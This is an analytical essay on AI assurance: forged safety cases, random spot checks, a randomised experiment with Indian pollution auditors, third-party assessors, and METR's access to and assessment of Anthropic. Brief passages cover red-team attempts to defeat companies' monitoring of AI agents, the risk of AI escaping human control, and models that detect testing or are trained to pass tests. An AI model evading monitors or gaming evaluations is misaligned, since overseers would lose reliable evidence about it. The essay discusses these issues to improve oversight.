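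Audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They had also chosen the 32 companies from lists of employers known to have published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. An employer that published nothing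 was therefore less likely to face this review than one that published a flawed audit.

Otherwise the city mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. The department now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) predicted that it would enforce more aggressively in general.

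Few organisations check whether their documented controls work, according to an OECD finding cited in the November 2025 update of the International AI Safety Report. A company might, for instance, have a written procedure for shutting down a misbehaving AI system but never have tested the procedure.

### When good documents become cheap

As Toffel and Short argued about voluntary environmental schemes, a signal is reliable only if bad companies cannot afford to fake it. A safety case that the buyer cannot check against the system is also a signal, and the same condition applies to it.

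Suppose a convincing safety case wins a contract worth $300,000 in profit. A careful developer already has its test results and spends $40,000 writing them up, so it gains $260,000. A careless developer has no results and would have to pay engineers $350,000 to invent a consistent set of hazards, analyses and test reports, so it would lose $50,000. Only the careful developer submits a safety case, so a buyer who receives one has evidence that the developer was careful, even without checking every page.

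Language models now write long, plausible documents very cheaply. If they reduce the cost of a safety case to $10,000 for the careful developer and $20,000 for the careless one, both will submit one. The careless developer gains $280,000, almost as much as its rival, and the buyer can no longer tell them apart by the quality of the writing. Asking for a longer document doesn't help, because the extra pages cost almost nothing.

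The buyer can restore the difference by checking whether the document is true. Suppose a developer caught with an invented safety case loses the contract and pays a $1 million penalty. If *q* is the chance of being caught, the careless developer's average gain is

(1 − *q*) × $300,000 − *q* × $1,000,000 − $20,000

which falls below zero once *q* exceeds about 22 percent. The buyer doesn't have to catch every false document, but it does need a penalty it can collect. A start-up with no money has little to fear from a $1 million fine, so the buyer might hold back part of the payment instead.

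### Keeping the document tied to the system

One remedy is machine-produced evidence, which the National Academies committee preferred. If the leak rate in the Nimrod's safety case had come directly from maintenance records, it could hardly have been as low as one leak in a million flying hours.

Automation helps less with the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Ramakrishna and colleagues designed a tool to assemble safety cases and illustrated it with automatic braking for a radio-controlled car. The tool matched claims about the car's parts with stored test results and the conditions under which those results applied. For example, the camera worked best in even light within a certain range of brightness. The developers still had to judge when the evidence was sufficient. Such a tool could assemble an equally tidy safety case from invented test results.

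Another remedy is to keep responsibility with the people who work on the system. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Lord Cullen's inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and senior executives said the value of their employees' contributions had surprised them. This evidence comes from experienced people, but nobody compared systems whose safety cases were written by consultants with similar systems whose safety cases were written by employees.

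The Nimrod also shows that involving the builder is not enough, since BAE Systems made it. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the safety cases instead, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. For an AI product, the equivalent would be the engineers who maintain the model and the people who use it every day. The benefits agency's caseworkers would know whether they really review each closure. But the engineers will want their product approved, so somebody else has to challenge what they write.

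A regulator could also require developers to record the evidence against their own claims, such as failed tests, complaints and unresolved hazards, and explain what they did about each. The Nimrod's safety case would then have had to include the fortnightly leaks and the burst pipe of 2004, and BAE Systems could not lawfully have hidden how many hazards remained open. The main support for this remedy is the reasoning behind Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters and the harm that concealment did in the Nimrod case. New York's experience suggests that companies will resist recording facts that could help somebody sue them. The law would have to make the consequences of hiding a known failure worse than those of admitting it, or limit the use of honest records in court.

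The most direct remedy is to spot-check the system itself. An inspector who took the Nimrod's safety case to the hangar could have checked whether the fire extinguisher was there. The Comptroller's test calls in New York were also spot checks, and they showed what happened to real complaints instead of what the procedures required.

The benefits agency could pick 100 test claims at random from its supplier's log, which shows no failures, and run them again on the version it is buying. If the supplier invented the results and the assistant wrongly closes one valid claim in 50, the agency has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one wrongful closure. If the assistant fails once in 500 cases, the chance is only 18 percent. At that rate, the agency would need to rerun about 125 claims to reach the 22 percent that deters the careless developer in the earlier example. Rerunning claims takes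 little work because the log already includes the right answers. But a rerun won't reveal that a supplier tested honestly on unusually easy claims, so the agency should add some new claims of its own.

### Records after an accident

Records can be useful even when they fail to prevent an accident. Enemy forces near the Nimrod's crash site cut short the examination of the wreckage, most of which later disappeared. But searchers had taken photographs and recovered crucial recording equipment, and the RAF's board of inquiry established the most probable causes. The safety case documents, though poor, later helped to show which hazards BAE Systems had left open and who had approved its work.

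An AI developer should keep the inputs, outputs and model version behind important decisions, even if no reviewer asks for them before release. Logs the system creates as it runs usually help an investigator more than a description written to win approval, because nobody chose their contents to support a conclusion.

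## Who can check the evidence, and who pays the checker?

The benefits agency can easily rerun 100 test claims, but judging whether the supplier ran the right tests takes more skill. The supplier knows much more than the agency about where its assistant fails. It also chooses what to test, and it gains if the results look good.

Suppose the assistant wrongly closes one in 200 valid handwritten claims but only one in 5,000 typed ones, and a fifth of claimants write by hand. Its overall failure rate is about one in 860, above the limit of one in 1,000. On a representative sample of 3,000 valid claims, it has a 3 percent chance of making no mistakes. If the supplier tests only typed claims, that chance rises to 55 percent, without any false entries in the test log. When a $1 million bonus or protection from lawsuits depends on the result, the supplier has a strong reason to leave out handwritten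 claims.

An inspector enforcing a process mandate could confirm that the supplier ran 3,000 tests and filed the results. An assessor judging the evidence has to notice which claims are missing and work out how much that matters. This takes scientific judgement, and for some claims there is little settled science to apply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Writing in her own name, she worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. The companies seldom make standardised claims that an assessor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has an agreed method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. An assessor can therefore do much more today for the benefits agency than for a government worried about losing control of AI.

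### An experiment with pollution auditors

Even a skilled assessor may not report what it finds if the company it is checking can replace it. The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and reported to the state regulator, but the factory chose and paid the auditor.

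Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for the new system, leaving 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- A lottery, not the plant, decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
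- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements (a "back-check").
- In the second year, auditors whose readings had been closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had picked a convenient number. Across the main pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better hiring alone does not explain the improvement.

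The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, which is modest compared with the large differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that knew their true emissions.

Because the researchers assigned the plants at random, this is much stronger than most evidence about assurance. But they tested the four changes as a package, so the separate effects of the lottery and the bonus are unknown. The result also depended on a regulator with the power to punish, since honest reporting would have given the plants little reason to clean up if nobody had acted on it.

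### What could carry over to AI

The benefits agency could copy all four changes. Agencies that buy similar assistants could pay into a common fund and pick an assessor at random for each product. The assessor would choose the test claims, and a second team would repeat one in five assessments with new claims.

The repeat checks matter because central payment doesn't stop an assessor from being lazy. Suppose the fee is $100,000, and the work costs $70,000 to do properly or $10,000 to fake, so faking it adds $60,000 to the assessor's profit. If the second team repeats one assessment in five and recognises three-quarters of the fakes, a cheat has a 15 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $400,000 to deter cheating. Losing future work might be enough, but an honest assessment earns only $30,000 in profit, so it would take 13 or 14 of them to make up $400,000. A firm that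 expects only two or three more would still gain by cheating, unless the fund held back part of its earlier fees.

Assigning assessors by lottery also requires several who could each do the job. There may be dozens for a benefits assistant, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. A government could still choose among that handful instead of leaving the choice to the developer. If a law licensed private verifiers but let developers choose among them, developers could still pick the most lenient.

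The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to transfer. Two teams measuring the same chimney or sampling the same agency's claims should get similar results. But two teams looking for dangerous behaviour in a general-purpose model may find different things because one was more inventive. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, both would have a reason to run only the obvious tests. For this work, it makes more sense to pay extra for confirmed failures that the developer missed.

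### What an AI assessor does

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) sets out one of the more detailed procedures for outside assessors. The procedure is meant to cover both how an organisation built a system and how well the system turned out.

The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects. The assessor then interviews them about every stage from the original purpose to monitoring after release, and collects the data, code, models and documents. Each topic gets two grades, one for the process and one for the outcome, on a scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". For example, when grading whether the system suits the organisation, the assessor gives the lowest process grade if the team never considered how people do the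 task today, and the lowest outcome grade if the old way of working was better.

Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings, in language borrowed from financial auditing. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The others mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or follows best practice. An explicit rating for inadequate access is a good idea because it prevents a supplier from getting a report with no bad findings by refusing to show its data.

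Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They also gave six experienced practitioners a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. They concluded that the procedure was usable in different organisations and effective at finding problems specific to each system.

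Kim and colleagues called this evidence exploratory, and it is limited. The people who designed the procedure also ran the trials, and they recruited the six experts through their own contacts and referrals. Neither trial included anyone from the communities the systems affected, although the procedure calls for it. Nobody has yet followed a system over time to see whether it improved after an assessment. That would be the most useful next test, ideally with some systems randomly chosen not to be assessed.

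The benefits agency also can't tell from a "best practice" rating how many valid claims the assistant will close. It would still need a figure for that, and could use the procedure to judge whether the people who produced the figure were competent.

### How far inside assessors get

An assessor can judge only what a developer lets it see. The largest developers have quickly expanded that access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, and each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the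 report.

Assessors have also attacked the companies' safeguards from inside. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

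Companies that share secrets with an assessor take a risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its largest investigation so far, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

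The two organisations had already disagreed about the evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer who only read the report could not have told whether the conclusion was false or just poorly argued.

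In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The company expressed more doubt in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

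In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For the main assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or get a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and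 capabilities.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent, to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

| Basis for the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
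| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including secret evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but its results are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

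METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Without that term, readers might have mistaken the published benchmarks for the whole case. Any buyer or government hiring an assessor should ask for the same right.

In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public but did not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

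Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says that competitors would benefit, but they would not if the committee kept the material confidential. The company could reasonably set conditions on how the committee would protect the material and who would interpret it, but these concerns don't justify refusing to share it. A government body with technical staff, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could read the full version on Parliament's behalf and report whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

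### Independence without payment

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. This arrangement avoids the most obvious fault of the old Gujarat system, in which each plant paid its own auditor.

A developer can influence an assessor without paying it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator without access has much less to offer the public, so the power to refuse access can work rather like the power to withhold a fee. One member of the METR team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

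None of this means that METR softened its conclusions. It contradicted the company's public account in two reviews, and Anthropic broadly accepted the later findings. Still, a system shouldn't depend on every assessor being willing to displease the company it assesses. In Gujarat, the auditors reported their full results to a regulator, whereas METR's readers saw only what Anthropic allowed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* also explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

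A company could reduce this problem by letting someone other than its managers choose the assessor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. A legal right of access would go further, since the developer could no longer punish a critical assessor by withdrawing its access.

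### When the test itself goes bad

A poor test can mislead even an honest assessor. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that AI oversight relies too heavily on measurements that AI companies help to shape. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be judged start working towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. Schools teach to the test, for example. Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI because developers organise their work around benchmark scores, and a model can learn to do well on a test without anyone intending it to.

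Their clearest evidence is that test questions have leaked into training data. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included parts of several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, and researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. A high score could therefore reflect earlier exposure to the questions rather than ability.

A model's parameters change when a developer trains it, not when it takes a test. A developer that never sees the test questions cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. The developer can still train on similar questions, so secret tests also become less useful over time, though more slowly than public ones.

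The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for optimism. After the pollution limit became a target, the auditors' readings became much less informative. They became informative again once the auditors' incentives changed, because they measured the pollution itself. The benefits agency is in a similar position when caseworkers re-examine real closures. A supplier that improves its result on this measure by making fewer wrongful closures has done what the agency wanted.

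The argument is much stronger where a test can only stand in for the real concern. Choosing assessors by lottery would not make a set of questions about weapons a better substitute for a weapons attack. Repeating the test would expose an invented score, but it would not reveal that a model had been trained to pass. Models that detect signs of testing are as hard for an honest assessor to evaluate as for a dishonest one. METR's benchmark figures show how hard such scores are to interpret. Progress looked slower when METR included every developer's models, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum.

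Gasser and colleagues propose that regulators keep checking whether each test still predicts what happens in use. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading models that all score alike, and rising scores without better results in practice. They also want several measures instead of one combined score, evaluators with different incentives, and tests that expire unless someone revalidates them. By that standard, the single rating in the Carnegie Mellon procedure leaves out too much information, although the separate grades behind it would help.

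These are sensible remedies, and an expiry date is easy to write into a contract. But a buyer that replaces all its tests every year can't tell whether this year's model is better than last year's. Keeping some old questions alongside the new ones would preserve the comparison.

Their preference for specifying procedures over fixed measures is more doubtful. They want engineers, outside researchers and affected users to meet regularly and ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Such a group might notice a harm that no test covers. But a supplier could hold every meeting and change nothing, which is the usual weakness of a process mandate. The group's conclusions would be more useful if each meeting had to produce a testable claim.

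### Too few people who can check

METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work to answer one main question about one company. Answering the same question for 12 developers twice a year would take about 14 full-time specialists. A large government could afford them, but AI companies want to hire the same people, as the job offer to a member of METR's team shows.

Governments have struggled to identify and use their own experts. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon had not fully defined and identified its AI workforce, and so could not properly assess its needs. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law, described earlier, suffered because the responsible officials did not consult the city's own technologists. Public bodies also get expertise from outside. METR, for instance, says it gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

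A government can repeat a sample of assessments rather than all of them. If it repeated one in five, as Gujarat did, it would need about three specialists instead of the 14, plus people to choose the assessors and act on the findings. It couldn't cut much further without losing the ability to recognise bad work. A government that hires outside assessors because it has no experts will also have trouble telling which assessors are good.

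As with designing a risk process, a fixed cost is hardest on small suppliers. The $120,000 audit in the earlier example would take 6 percent of the annual revenue of a supplier earning $2 million. If each supplier has to pay for its own audit, the rule may drive out small firms whose products are just as safe. Kim and colleagues would ideally repeat their assessment after every stage of development, or about seven times. In their first trial, interviews took at most eight hours of staff time, so seven rounds would take up to 56 hours. Even a small firm could manage that, but gathering the data, code and documents each time would take longer.

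A common fund could charge all suppliers the same percentage of their revenue. Large suppliers would object to subsidising their competitors, though they would also gain from a market in which buyers could trust test results. The fund could save money by assessing a widely used language model once and sharing the findings with every small supplier that builds on it. Each supplier would then pay only to test what it had added and how the whole product performs for its customers.
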